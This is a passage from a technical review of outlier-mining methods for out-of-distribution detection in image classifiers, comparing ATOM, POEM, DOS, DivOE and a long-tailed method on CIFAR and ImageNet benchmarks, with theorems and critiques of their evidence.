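For house numbers, training on the hardest outliers works best. Chen and colleagues treat this pool as free of house numbers, so a picture that the classifier wrongly accepts is a real outlier. For both CIFAR datasets, the best value of $q$ is 0.125. Raising $q$ from 0 to 0.125 makes little difference for CIFAR-10 but lowers the error for CIFAR-100 from 44.38% to 26.91%. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, so a web picture is probably more likely to belong to one of them.

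Skipping is a crude remedy because a picture of an ordinary dog and one of a fox that the classifier takes for a dog can have the same score, and ATOM then either trains on both or skips both. Contamination therefore limits how hard the selected outliers can be, and with a more contaminated pool, a developer has to give up more of the useful ones. Other methods try to remove the ID pictures from the pool first. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes SCOOD, a benchmark whose unlabelled pool deliberately includes ID pictures, and two methods that use clustering to find those pictures.

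A developer also has to choose $q$ without seeing the test outliers. Chen and colleagues used 10,000 other pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images as validation data and averaged the error over four versions of them: unaltered, damaged, deliberately perturbed, and both damaged and perturbed. They chose 0.125 for CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100 they chose 0.5, mainly because it did better on damaged pictures. Their main result for CIFAR-100 is therefore 32.30%, whereas 0.125 would have given 26.91%. The validation pictures come from the same contaminated pool as the training outliers, so some apparent errors may be correct acceptances of ID pictures.

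### What mining and perturbation each contribute

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, usually too small for a person to notice, chosen to make a model give a wrong output. In these tests, each colour value in a picture could change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. An attacker tries to make a detector treat an unfamiliar input as familiar. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a detector accepts a perturbed picture of a mailbox as a traffic sign, and the classifier then labels it a speed limit sign.

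To measure this, they count an OOD image as an error if any allowed change to it gets it accepted. With $\Omega(x)$ as the set of allowed changes to $x$, the error rate is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{OOD}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Omega(x)} \mathbf{1}\{\text{the detector accepts } x+\delta\}\Big]$$

Nobody can try every possible change, so the measured error is a lower bound on the worst-case error. Plain Outlier Exposure fails almost completely on this measure. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, its error rises from 3.66% on ordinary OOD images to 99.94% on perturbed ones. Its AUROC falls to 0.34%, so the detector almost always scores a perturbed OOD image as more in-distribution than a real CIFAR-10 image.

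ATOM counters this by perturbing half of the outliers in each training batch. Chen and colleagues also trained two partial versions of the method. One perturbs outliers but selects them at random. The other, NTOM (Natural Training with informative Outlier Mining), selects outliers as ATOM does but doesn't perturb them. The table shows the share of OOD images accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID images.

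| ID data | Test images | Random outliers, perturbed (%) | NTOM (%) | ATOM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 2.65 | 1.87 | 1.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | Perturbed | 44.31 | 99.90 | 20.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 51.50 | 36.94 | 32.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | Perturbed | 70.33 | 99.97 | 38.72 |

The random version and ATOM use the same loss and perturbations and differ only in their choice of outliers. Mining removes a little over a third of the errors on ordinary images and about half on perturbed images. But mining alone gives no protection against perturbations, as the NTOM column shows. Selecting hard images makes the detector more accurate on similar images, but perturbations exploit weaknesses that unaltered images don't expose.

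Mining also helped with ordinary damage such as blur, noise and simulated weather. Chen and colleagues made 75 damaged versions of each OOD image and tested the detector on the version with the lowest OOD score. Mining reduced the error from 42.28% to 25.26% for CIFAR-10, although ATOM never trained on damaged images. For CIFAR-100 the error fell only from 99.70% to 93.15%, so the detector still accepted a damaged version of almost every OOD image.

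### How firm the evidence for mining is

Chen and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so readers can't tell how much the results vary by chance. For CIFAR-10, the gain on ordinary images is less than one percentage point and AUROC hardly changes (99.11% to 99.20%). For CIFAR-100, the gain is much larger, and AUROC rises from 89.62% to 93.06%.

On CIFAR-100, however, a random draw has an error of 51.50%, worse than any quarter of the sample ranked by difficulty, including the easiest (38.56%). The settings $q = 0$, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 correspond to these quarters, from the hardest to the easiest. A random draw takes about equally from all four, so one would expect its error to lie between those of the best and worst quarters, as it does for CIFAR-10. The usual explanation for mining, that harder outliers are more informative, can't account for the CIFAR-100 result. Contamination may explain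 why the easiest quarter beats a random draw, because that quarter excludes ID pictures. But the hardest quarter should contain the most ID pictures, and it beats the random draw too. Chance variation between runs could be part of the reason.

Most of the experiments use DenseNet, but Chen and colleagues repeated the main comparison with WideResNet, which gives some reassurance that the results don't depend on the architecture. With WideResNet, ATOM had an error of 30.52% on ordinary images for CIFAR-100, compared with 46.14% for Outlier Exposure. The two methods also differ in their losses and use of perturbation, so this result supports ATOM as a whole more than it supports mining. ATOM's advantage on perturbed images depended more on the architecture. ACET, an earlier method that trains on perturbed random outliers, had an error of 74.45% for CIFAR-10 with DenseNet, 53.9 points worse than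 ATOM. With WideResNet, the difference was only 6.6 points (40.22% versus 33.66%).

The error also varies widely across the six test sets, which the averages don't show. Two of the sets use the same scene photographs, cropped to a small patch in one and shrunk in the other. For CIFAR-10, ATOM's error on perturbed images was 0.38% for the patches and 52.76% for the shrunken photographs.

The method did not reduce the classifier's accuracy, which was 95.20% on CIFAR-10 compared with 94.39% for ordinary training. Its main drawback is that training took about 21 hours, against 5 hours for Outlier Exposure. Most of that time was probably spent perturbing the outliers, since ACET, which also perturbs outliers but does no mining, took 17 hours.

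ATOM did worse on perturbed images when other researchers retested it. Chen and colleagues had reported an AUROC of 88.94% for CIFAR-10, or 83.78% after a more thorough search for harmful changes. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) allowed changes of the same size and measured 44.7% for CIFAR-10, which is worse than guessing, and 72.8% for CIFAR-100. When they also perturbed ID images to make the detector reject them, ATOM's AUROC fell to 15.6% for CIFAR-10 and 8.9% for CIFAR-100. This is unsurprising, because ATOM perturbs only outliers in training, but it means an attacker could still make the detector reject valid inputs.

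Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, trained several methods for CIFAR-10 with the same network and outlier pool. Averaged over their six test sets, ATOM's AUROC was about 65% when they perturbed the OOD images and about 9% when they perturbed the ID images. On ordinary images, where the results bear more directly on mining, ATOM averaged 96.7% and Outlier Exposure 96.6%, with ATOM ahead on three test sets and behind on the other three. Chen and colleagues used a different pool from *HALO*'s TIN597, so the advantage they found on ordinary images may depend on the pool from which ATOM selects.

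### The effect of a different pool

Chen and colleagues tested this dependence by replacing 80 Million Tiny Images with ImageNet-RC, a set of about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. They shrank each photograph to 64 pixels square and cut random 32-pixel patches from it. Some ImageNet classes overlap with the CIFAR classes, but a small patch often misses the labelled object. The errors below are again for ordinary OOD images, at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

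| ID data | Method | 80 Million Tiny Images (%) | ImageNet-RC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier Exposure | 3.66 | 9.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM | 1.69 | 4.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier Exposure | 49.21 | 18.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM | 32.30 | 15.49 |

On CIFAR-100, switching the outlier pool from 80 Million Tiny Images to ImageNet-RC reduced ATOM's error from 32.30% to 15.49%. That reduction of about 17 points is nearly as large as the 19 points from mining in the old pool. Outlier Exposure, which does no selection, improved by 31 points, so ATOM's lead over it shrank from 17 points to three. A developer with a CIFAR-100 classifier would have done better to draw outliers at random from ImageNet-RC than to mine 80 Million Tiny Images.

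The pattern was the same on perturbed images. With the new pool, error for CIFAR-100 fell from 76.27% to 26.23% with ACET, which draws its outliers at random, and from 38.72% to 18.32% with ATOM.

Lower contamination is a likely reason for ATOM's gain on CIFAR-100. Chen and colleagues found that $q = 0$ worked best with ImageNet-RC for all three ID datasets, which they attribute to the pool having far fewer near-duplicates of ID pictures. Part of the gain therefore comes from using the hardest outliers, which were harmful in the old pool. ImageNet-RC also resembles several of the test sets in format, since they too consist of cropped or shrunken photographs. This may have contributed, but it should also have helped the CIFAR-10 classifier, whose errors more than doubled with the new pool.

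So no pool is best for every task, and mining can't supply what a pool lacks. *RODEO* (2025) criticizes ATOM and two similar methods, which do well in general, for falling short when the normal data are far from their fixed set of outliers. Similarly, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Outlier Exposure, which uses random outliers, improved detection on most tests for new kinds of object but not on handwritten digits, probably because the digits differ so much from natural photographs.

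### The Gaussian theorem

Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about when mining helps, using a much simpler detector than a neural network. The ID data are points with $d$ coordinates drawn from a Gaussian distribution $\mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2 I)$, so each coordinate varies independently around its mean with standard deviation $\sigma$. When $d$ is large, nearly all of these points lie at a distance of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from the centre $\mu$. The detector accepts $x$ if it lies inside a ball with centre $u$ and radius $r$:

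$$\lVert x-u \rVert_2 \le r$$

The test-time OOD data can have any distribution that puts at most a small share $\kappa$ of its points within a distance $R$ of $\mu$, where

$$R = \sigma\sqrt{d} + \sigma\gamma + \epsilon\sqrt{d}$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the margin between ID and OOD data. A perturbation can change each coordinate by at most $\epsilon$, so it can move a point by at most $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$.

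If the developer knew $\mu$, a ball around it with radius $\sigma\sqrt{d}+\sigma\gamma$ would be a good detector. It would reject at most a fraction $\exp(-c\gamma^2)$ of the ID data, for some constant $c$, and accept at most a fraction $\kappa$ of the OOD data even after perturbation. But the developer has to estimate $\mu$, and the average of $n_{\text{in}}$ ID points is off by about $\sigma\sqrt{d/n_{\text{in}}}$. Reducing this error to about $\sigma\gamma$ takes roughly $d/\gamma^2$ ID points.

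**How outliers help to find the centre.** The theorem assumes that some auxiliary outliers are informative, meaning that they lie on a sphere of radius $\sigma_o\sqrt{d}$ around $\mu$, somewhat outside the ID data. It also assumes that their density everywhere on the sphere is at least $\eta$ times that of a uniform distribution, for some constant $\eta > 0$, so they surround the ID data.

The learning rule starts from the average of the ID points, $\bar{x}$, and looks for a better centre within a distance $s$ of it. Of all the candidate centres $p$, it picks the one with the fewest outliers $\tilde{x}_i$ closer than some distance $t$, allowing for perturbation:

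$$u = \underset{p:\,\lVert p-\bar{x}\rVert_2 \le s}{\arg\min}\; \frac{1}{n_{\text{out}}}\sum_{i=1}^{n_{\text{out}}} \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{\lVert \tilde{x}_i+\delta-p\rVert_2 < t\}$$

In two dimensions, the ID data would form a disc and the informative outliers a ring around it. A circle centred at $\mu$ and slightly smaller than the ring contains no outliers. If the circle moves to one side, it takes in outliers on that side, so we can detect a wrong centre by counting the outliers inside the circle.

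**Why easy outliers don't help.** A realistic pool also contains other points. Chen and colleagues model it as a mixture of informative outliers $U$, easy outliers $Q$ and ID data $P$, with a small weight $\nu$:

$$U_{\text{mix}} = \nu U + (1-2\nu)Q + \nu P$$

The easy outliers come from a very wide Gaussian and make up most of the pool. They lie far outside every circle the rule considers, so they add nothing to any candidate's count and don't help the rule separate good centres from bad ones, however many there are. The ID points that contaminate the pool can make the rule favour a worse centre, because a well-placed circle contains them and each one counts against it as a wrongly accepted outlier, while a badly placed circle may leave some of them out.

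Mining keeps only points whose distance from $\bar{x}$ falls in an interval $[a, b]$ around the sphere's radius. The upper limit removes the easy outliers and the lower limit removes the ID points, much as ATOM leaves out both ends of its sorted list.

**What Proposition 1 claims.** The proposition requires that perturbations are small compared with the margin ($\sigma^2\gamma^2 \ge C\epsilon\sigma_o d$, for a large constant $C$) and that the easy outliers are very far away. It also requires the informative outliers to be clearly outside the ID data but not much further out:

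$$\sigma_o - \sigma > \frac{C\sigma\gamma^2}{\sqrt{d}} \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma_o < C\sigma$$

For any failure probability $\alpha$, the developer needs enough ID points,

$$n_{\text{in}} \ge \frac{Cd\,\log(1/\alpha)}{\gamma^4}$$

and enough auxiliary points,

$$n_{\text{out}} \ge \frac{\log(d\sigma/\alpha)}{\nu^2\eta^2}\,\exp(C\gamma^4)$$

With suitable values of $s$, $t$, $a$ and $b$, the resulting detector then has a probability of at least $1-\alpha$ of rejecting no more than $\exp(-c\gamma^2)$ of the ID data and accepting no more than $\kappa$ of the OOD data, perturbed or not. A detector that is given $\mu$ has the same guarantees.

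Training on the outliers reduces the number of ID points needed by a factor of about $\gamma^2$. The average of the ID points now only has to come within $\sigma\gamma^2$ of the centre instead of $\sigma\gamma$, because training on the outliers corrects the remaining error. In an example from Chen and colleagues, $\gamma = d^{1/8}$, and the number of ID points needed falls from about $d^{3/4}$ to about $\sqrt{d}$. For a CIFAR picture, which has $d = 3{,}072$ colour values, the number would fall from about 413 to 55, ignoring constants and logarithms.

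The developer pays for this with outliers. Their required number grows exponentially in $\gamma^4$, which can make it enormous in high dimensions. It is far smaller if the informative outliers are spread perfectly evenly over the sphere ($\eta = 1$). In that case the developer can simply take the average of the mined outliers as the centre, and needs only

$$n_{\text{out}} \ge \frac{Cd}{\gamma^2\nu^2}\log\frac{d}{\alpha}$$

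provided that $d$ is also large compared with $\log(n_{\text{out}}/\alpha)$. The shortcut depends on the even spread, since outliers that are denser on one side would pull the average towards that side.

The theorem supports selecting outliers at a middling distance, but it doesn't show that ATOM will find the right ones. It shows only that suitable limits $a$ and $b$ exist, and the proof sets them using the radius of the sphere, which a developer wouldn't know. More importantly, the theorem assumes that the informative outliers surround the ID data. A pool of web pictures could have many hard outliers that resemble dogs and none that resemble ships. ATOM's ranking would not reveal this gap, because two outliers can have the same OOD score for different reasons.

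*Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) presents a later method of the same kind, which therefore selects outliers by what they resemble. It is for ID data in which some classes have many examples and others few. The method scores each outlier by the total probability the classifier gives to the rare classes, then selects a balanced mixture of outliers that resemble common classes, rare classes or neither.

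## POEM and DOS, which spread the selection over different kinds of outlier

ATOM selects outliers by a single ranking from its current classifier. If the classifier mistakenly scores an outlier as easy, ATOM doesn't train on it, so the mistake may persist. The outliers ranked hardest may also be much alike. For example, a cat-and-dog classifier that has trouble with foxes could end up training only on foxes and learn nothing about teddy bears. POEM addresses the first problem by scoring the pool with slightly different weights in each epoch, and DOS addresses the second by sorting the candidates into groups and taking one outlier from each.

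### The boundary score in POEM

Ming, Fan and Li (2022), in *POEM*, add a second branch to the classifier. It computes one number, $f_{\text{outlier}}(x)$, which the sigmoid function turns into the probability that $x$ is an outlier:

$$p(\text{outlier}\mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f_{\text{outlier}}(x)}}$$

A value of 3 means about 95%, −3 means about 5%, and 0 means 50%. The inputs with a value of 0 form the estimated boundary between ID data and outliers. POEM prefers outliers close to it, so it ranks them by the boundary score

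$$G(x) = -\lvert f_{\text{outlier}}(x)\rvert$$

The highest score is 0, for an outlier exactly on the boundary, and the score falls on both sides. With $q = 0$, ATOM would instead start with an outlier that has a 5% outlier probability, because the detector wrongly accepts it. POEM gives that outlier a score of −3, the same as one with a probability of 95%, and ranks an outlier at 50% above both.

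The rule probably offers some protection against contamination, since an ordinary dog in the pool should have a strongly negative $f_{\text{outlier}}$ and a low boundary score. Ming and colleagues see POEM's lack of an equivalent of $q$ as an advantage. But POEM also skips a fox that the detector confidently classifies as a dog, at least until training moves the boundary.

The true $f_{\text{outlier}}$ is unknown. POEM estimates it as $w^{\top}\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the list of features that the network computes just before its logits and $w$ is a list of weights. Ordinary regression would find the single best $w$. POEM uses Bayesian linear regression, which gives a probability distribution over all possible weights. It begins with a normal distribution, $\mathcal{N}(0,\Sigma)$, and updates it with stored examples whose target value is 3 for an outlier and −3 for an ID input. The updated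 distribution, or posterior, is

$$w \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\sigma^{-2}A^{-1}\Phi y,\; A^{-1}\big), \qquad A = \sigma^{-2}\Phi\Phi^{\top} + \Sigma^{-1}$$

The columns of $\Phi$ are the stored feature vectors, $y$ lists their targets, and $\sigma^2$ is the assumed variance of the noise in the targets. (The paper writes $A$ as $\Sigma_p$ and describes it as the covariance matrix, but the formula uses it as the inverse of the covariance.)

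Suppose there is one feature, and $\sigma^2$ and the initial variance of $w$ are both 1. After one outlier with a feature value of 1 and a target of 3, $A$ is 2, so $w$ has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.5. After 99 such outliers, $A$ is 100, the mean is 2.97 and the variance is 0.01. With more examples, the mean gets closer to 3, the weight that fits them, and the variance shrinks.

### Selecting with sampled weights

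POEM chooses outliers by drawing one $w$ from the posterior and ranking the pool as if that $w$ were correct. This is Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 for making repeated choices under uncertainty. The draws differ mainly in the weights that are still uncertain, so the choices that depend on those weights also vary.

Suppose each picture has two features, and the two are equal in nearly all the stored examples. Those examples determine the sum of the two weights, here 1, but barely constrain the difference between them. The average weights are (0.5, 0.5), and two plausible draws are (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5). The table gives the estimated $f_{\text{outlier}}$ for three candidates.

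| Candidate | Features | Average weights | First draw | Second draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3) | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| B | (3, 1) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| C | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If only one outlier can be selected, the average weights select C every time, but the first draw selects A and the second selects B. Once the network has trained on A or B, the stored examples include one with unequal features, which reduces the uncertainty about the difference between the weights.

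Each epoch of training goes as follows:

1. Draw 400,000 candidates at random from the full collection.
2. Compute their boundary scores with the current sampled $w$.
3. Select the 50,000 with the highest scores.
4. Train the network for one epoch on the ID data and these outliers, using the energy loss.
5. Store the new features, discard those more than four epochs old, and update the posterior.
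6. Draw a new $w$.

POEM's sampling may contribute little, because its store of 200,000 feature vectors could make the posterior so narrow that successive draws hardly differ. POEM would then behave almost like a rule with fixed weights. Running it with the average weights instead of sampled ones would show whether the sampling matters, but the ablations (experiments that change one part of the method at a time) vary only the loss, the pool and the number of outliers.

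### How much POEM gains

Ming and colleagues trained classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with ImageNet-RC as the outlier pool. They compared POEM with NTOM, the version of ATOM that mines outliers without perturbing them. They call NTOM greedy because it always follows its current scores. POEM reduced FPR95 by 1.84 percentage points on CIFAR-10 (42.0% in relative terms) and 4.82 points on CIFAR-100 (24.2%). FPR95 here, and for DOS and DivOE below, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs.

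The two methods also use different losses. One ablation gives POEM the reject-class loss that NTOM uses:

| Selection | Loss | CIFAR-10 FPR95 (%) | CIFAR-100 FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, $q = 0$ | Reject class | 4.38 | 19.96 |
| POEM | Reject class | 2.81 | 17.11 |
| Random | Energy | 4.62 | 19.25 |
| POEM | Energy | 2.54 | 15.14 |

On CIFAR-100, the selection rule accounts for 2.85 of the 4.82 points and the energy loss for the other 1.97. With the energy loss held fixed, POEM beats random selection by 2.08 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.11 on CIFAR-100. Both differences are larger than the standard deviation across POEM's five training runs, which was 0.56 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.16 on CIFAR-100. The averages again combine very different results across test sets. The released CIFAR-100 model accepted no pictures from two of the six sets and about half of those from another.

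POEM also did best with 80 Million Tiny Images as the pool. Its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 1.56%, compared with 3.27% for greedy selection and 3.38% for random selection with the energy loss.

Halving the pool lowered POEM's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 99.40% to 99.29% and raised its FPR95 from 2.54% to 4.23%. Ming and colleagues describe POEM as insensitive to pool size because the AUROC fell so little, but the rise in FPR95 removes most of its lead over both greedy and random selection. For pools that are small or very different from the ID data, they accept that training on auxiliary outliers may not be the best approach and suggest generating outliers instead.

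### What the POEM theorem compares

The paper offers a theorem in support of choosing outliers with high boundary scores. It models the features of ID data as $\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2 I)$ and those of outliers as $\mathcal{N}(-\mu,\sigma^2 I)$, two round clouds on opposite sides of the origin. A detector with weights $\theta$ accepts $x$ when $\theta^{\top}x$ is positive. Its error rate is the same for both clouds and falls as $\mu^{\top}\theta/(\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)$ rises. The weights come from $n$ ID points $x'_i$ and $n$ outliers $x_i$:

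$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{2n}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} x'_i - \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i\Big)$$

In this model the boundary score is $G(x) = -2\lvert x^{\top}\mu\rvert/\sigma^2$. If the chosen outliers lie within $\epsilon$ of the boundary on average, meaning that the average of $-G(x_i)$ is at most $\epsilon$, then with high probability

$$\mu^{\top}\hat\theta \;\ge\; \tfrac12\Big(\lVert\mu\rVert^2 - \sigma^{1/2}\lVert\mu\rVert^{3/2} - \tfrac{\sigma^2\epsilon}{2}\Big)$$

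The right-hand side grows as $\epsilon$ shrinks, so outliers closer to the boundary give a better guarantee. Ming and colleagues conclude that mining them reduces the number of examples needed.

However, the theorem only compares sets of outliers that are all near the boundary, not a random sample, which does better in this model. Random outliers have an average $x^{\top}\mu$ of $-\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, so $\mu^{\top}\hat\theta$ is about $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. Outliers on the boundary have $x^{\top}\mu = 0$, so $\mu^{\top}\hat\theta$ is half as large, with the same amount of noise in all the other directions. With $\sigma = 1$, $\lVert\mu\rVert = 3$, 1,000 features and 100 examples of each kind, the error rate is about 0.8% for random outliers and 4.7% for outliers on the boundary.

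This result doesn't show that mining harms neural networks, because the detector in the theorem depends on the average position of the outliers, whereas outliers past the margin add nothing to the energy loss. But the result does mean that the case for POEM depends on its experiments.

### One outlier from each cluster

Changing the weights between epochs varies the selection over time, but the 50,000 outliers in any one epoch can still be alike. In *DOS*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested how evenly greedy selection draws on a pool by dividing 300K Random Images, the replacement for 80 Million Tiny Images, into six clusters of similar pictures. Greedy selection for a CIFAR-100 classifier took nearly twice as many outliers from one cluster as from another.

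DOS, short for Diverse Outlier Sampling, forces the selection to be even. For each training batch of 64 ID pictures, it takes a group of candidates, sorts them into 64 clusters and selects one outlier from each cluster. The clustering method is K-means, which assigns each candidate to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. It tries to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{x\in C_i}\left\lVert \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert} - \mu_i\right\rVert^2$$

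where $z$ is the feature vector of candidate $x$, $C_i$ is a cluster and $\mu_i$ is its centre.

Dividing $z$ by its length keeps large feature vectors from dominating the clusters. Of the vectors (10, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first two point in the same direction but are 9 apart, while the last two point in different directions but are about 1.41 apart. K-means with two clusters would put the last two together. After normalisation, the first two coincide. A vector's length tends to reflect how confident the classifier is, and its direction is a better guide to what kind of picture it represents. Normalised features gave better detection than raw features in the DOS experiments.

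Within each cluster, DOS picks the outlier with the lowest reject probability. It trains on the picks with the reject-class loss, which the paper calls the absent category loss. Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier has six candidates in three clusters and room for three of them:

| Candidate | Cluster | Reject probability | Loss | Among the hardest three | Selected by DOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
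| Fox | Wild dogs | 0.05 | 3.00 | Yes | Yes |
| Wolf | Wild dogs | 0.10 | 2.30 | Yes | No |
| Jackal | Wild dogs | 0.15 | 1.90 | Yes | No |
| Teddy bear | Soft toys | 0.30 | 1.20 | No | Yes |
| Toy rabbit | Soft toys | 0.60 | 0.51 | No | No |
| Tree bark | Textures | 0.80 | 0.22 | No | Yes |

Ranking by hardness selects three wild dogs with a total loss of 7.20, while DOS selects a fox, a teddy bear and a piece of bark with a total loss of 4.42. DOS gives up some immediate effect on the classifier to cover more kinds of outlier. Including the bark adds little if the classifier would reject bark anyway, but it helps if training on wild dogs alone would make the classifier forget how to reject it.

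Clustering should also limit the effect of contamination. If the pool includes many ordinary dogs, a ranking by hardness could select little else, but DOS can select at most one dog from each cluster.

### Separating variety from hardness

Jiang and colleagues first tested whether variety helps, regardless of how hard the outliers are. Using the six clusters from 300K Random Images, they trained one CIFAR-100 classifier on outliers from a single cluster and another on the same number spread evenly over all six. The second classifier had a much lower FPR95. This agrees with the 2018 experiment in which more outlier classes improved detection. But the test compared two extremes, and greedy selection falls between them because it favours some clusters without leaving any out.

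Their main experiments are more informative. The table compares three selection rules, with the same loss and number of selected outliers in each row. ImageNet-10 consists of ten ImageNet classes, and its outlier pool is the other 990.

| ID data | Outlier pool | Loss | Random FPR95 (%) | Greedy FPR95 (%) | DOS FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 300K Random Images | Reject class | 39.9 | 50.2 | 24.4 |
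| CIFAR-100 | 300K Random Images | Energy | 37.7 | 84.7 | 29.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-RC | Reject class | 7.6 | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet-10 | Other ImageNet classes | Reject class | 28.5 | 52.6 | 20.7 |

The paper's headline result, a reduction in average FPR95 of up to 25.79 percentage points, comes from the first row and compares DOS with greedy selection, which did worse than random selection. Compared with random selection under the same loss, DOS lowered average FPR95 by about 15.5 points in that setting and 4.4 points with ImageNet-RC. Its standard deviations over three runs were 1.36 and 0.15 points, respectively, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

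Greedy selection did worse than random selection in every row. With the energy loss, its AUROC was 52.44%, barely better than guessing. POEM also did badly on this pool, with an FPR95 of 55.7%, and its classification accuracy fell to 63.4%, compared with 75.5% for DOS. The pool's size may be part of the reason. POEM normally examines 400,000 candidates per epoch, more than this pool contains, so it would go through the same pictures every time and could train repeatedly on mostly the same ones. Jiang and colleagues used default settings for every method, and POEM's may not suit such a small pool.

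Cutting the outlier pool to a quarter of its size also raised the FPR95 of greedy selection on ImageNet-10 from 52.55% to 66.21%, while the FPR95 of DOS rose only from 20.71% to 21.97%.

These results show that selecting for hardness alone can be harmful and that combining hardness with variety can help. They don't show how much hardness adds once the selection is varied, because the comparison lacks a rule that picks at random within each cluster. In ablations, detection got worse as the number of clusters decreased, which makes the method more like ranking by hardness alone. The clustering method also mattered. On ImageNet-10, the FPR95 was 20.71% with K-means, 24.11% with a version of K-means for directions, 38.39% with agglomerative clustering, which repeatedly merges the closest groups, and 48.19% with a rule that picks candidates far apart from one another. The last two are worse than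 the random draw in the table, so spreading out the selection doesn't guarantee a better detector.

The advantage over random selection also depends on the loss. On ImageNet-10, random outliers with the uniform target from Outlier Exposure gave an FPR95 of 23.78%, only about three points worse than DOS. With fine-tuned CLIP, a large model already trained on pictures and captions, FPR95 was 4.13% for Outlier Exposure, 3.41% for DOS and 7.44% for greedy selection.

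### Extending a pool that lacks variety

A selection rule can only spread its picks over the kinds of outlier that the pool contains. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, therefore alter some of the outliers during training. Their method, DivOE, leaves half of each batch of outliers as it is and changes the other half in small steps:

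$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L_{\text{uniform}}(x^{(t)})\big)\Big)$$

Each step changes every colour value by $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the uniform-target loss, which makes the classifier more confident about the picture. The function $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ keeps the total change to each value within $\epsilon$. For example, the classifier might label a picture of a fox 55% dog before the changes and 90% dog after them. The classifier then trains on both halves.

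The calculation resembles the perturbation in ATOM, but its purpose is to improve detection of ordinary OOD inputs. On CIFAR-100, DivOE reduced the FPR95 of Outlier Exposure from 27.67% to 24.80%. Adding DivOE to POEM's selection rule also reduced FPR95, from 17.81% to 15.22% on CIFAR-10 and from 26.50% to 25.05% on CIFAR-100.

Altering every outlier made detection much worse than altering none:

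| Share of outliers altered | CIFAR-10 FPR95 (%) | CIFAR-100 FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.76 | 27.67 |
| Half | 11.66 | 24.80 |
| All | 22.05 | 43.18 |

A classifier trained only on altered outliers doesn't learn from ordinary ones. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence for choosing varied outliers over the most informative ones. Another possible explanation is that the classifier learns to recognise the alterations, as classifiers did in 2018 when the only outliers in their training data were noisy pictures.

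DivOE widens the range of OOD scores in the pool more than the range of subjects. According to the DivOE paper, an altered outlier is unlikely to change into a different kind of object, which keeps it from becoming a valid ID image. For the same reason, a pool without soft toys still has none after the alterations.

### Outliers that resemble common or rare classes

When some ID classes have far more examples than others, a detector tends to reject ID inputs from rare classes as unfamiliar and to accept outliers as members of common ones. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) therefore groups outliers by the classes they resemble.

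For a batch of $B$ ID images, the method draws $3B$ outliers at random and ranks them by how strongly the classifier associates them with rare classes rather than common ones. The top third counts as similar to rare classes, the middle third as neutral and the bottom third as similar to common classes. For the first three quarters of training, each batch contains $B/3$ outliers from each third. For the last quarter, the method uses only neutral outliers, which the paper describes as the most ambiguous and challenging.

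A separate experiment tested the selection rule on a version of CIFAR-100 whose classes have between five and 500 pictures. FPR95 in this paper is the share of ID inputs that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of outliers. Compared with random selection, the rule reduced FPR95 from 65.81% to 63.33%, raised AUROC from 74.15% to 75.29%, and raised classification accuracy from 40.11% to 41.70%.

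The balance itself probably did not produce this gain. The thirds come from ranking randomly drawn outliers, so choosing a batch at random would also give roughly equal numbers of each kind. With the paper's batch size of 256 and 768 candidates, a random batch would contain about 85 outliers from each third, usually within about six of that number. Enforcing equal numbers therefore changes very little. The final quarter of training, which uses only neutral outliers, differs much more from random selection and is a more likely source of the improvement.

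The middle third may not be neutral either, because if most of the pool resembles common classes, many of the outliers in the middle of the ranking will too. The ranking also doesn't use the reject probability, so any third can include outliers that the detector already handles easily. The method therefore balances resemblance but doesn't select for hardness, whereas DOS does both.

### Random selection with the same loss or a similar training time

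Zhu and colleagues reran random, greedy and POEM selection under the same conditions. They fine-tuned already trained classifiers with the energy loss and gave each method the same number of outliers. The outliers came from Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR classifiers and from a large set of other ImageNet pictures for the ImageNet-1K classifiers. They report averages with standard deviations.

| ID data | Random FPR95 (%) | Greedy FPR95 (%) | POEM FPR95 (%) |
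|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 18.15 ± 0.32 | 17.76 ± 0.84 | 17.81 ± 0.78 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.86 ± 0.26 | 27.58 ± 0.88 | 26.50 ± 0.10 |
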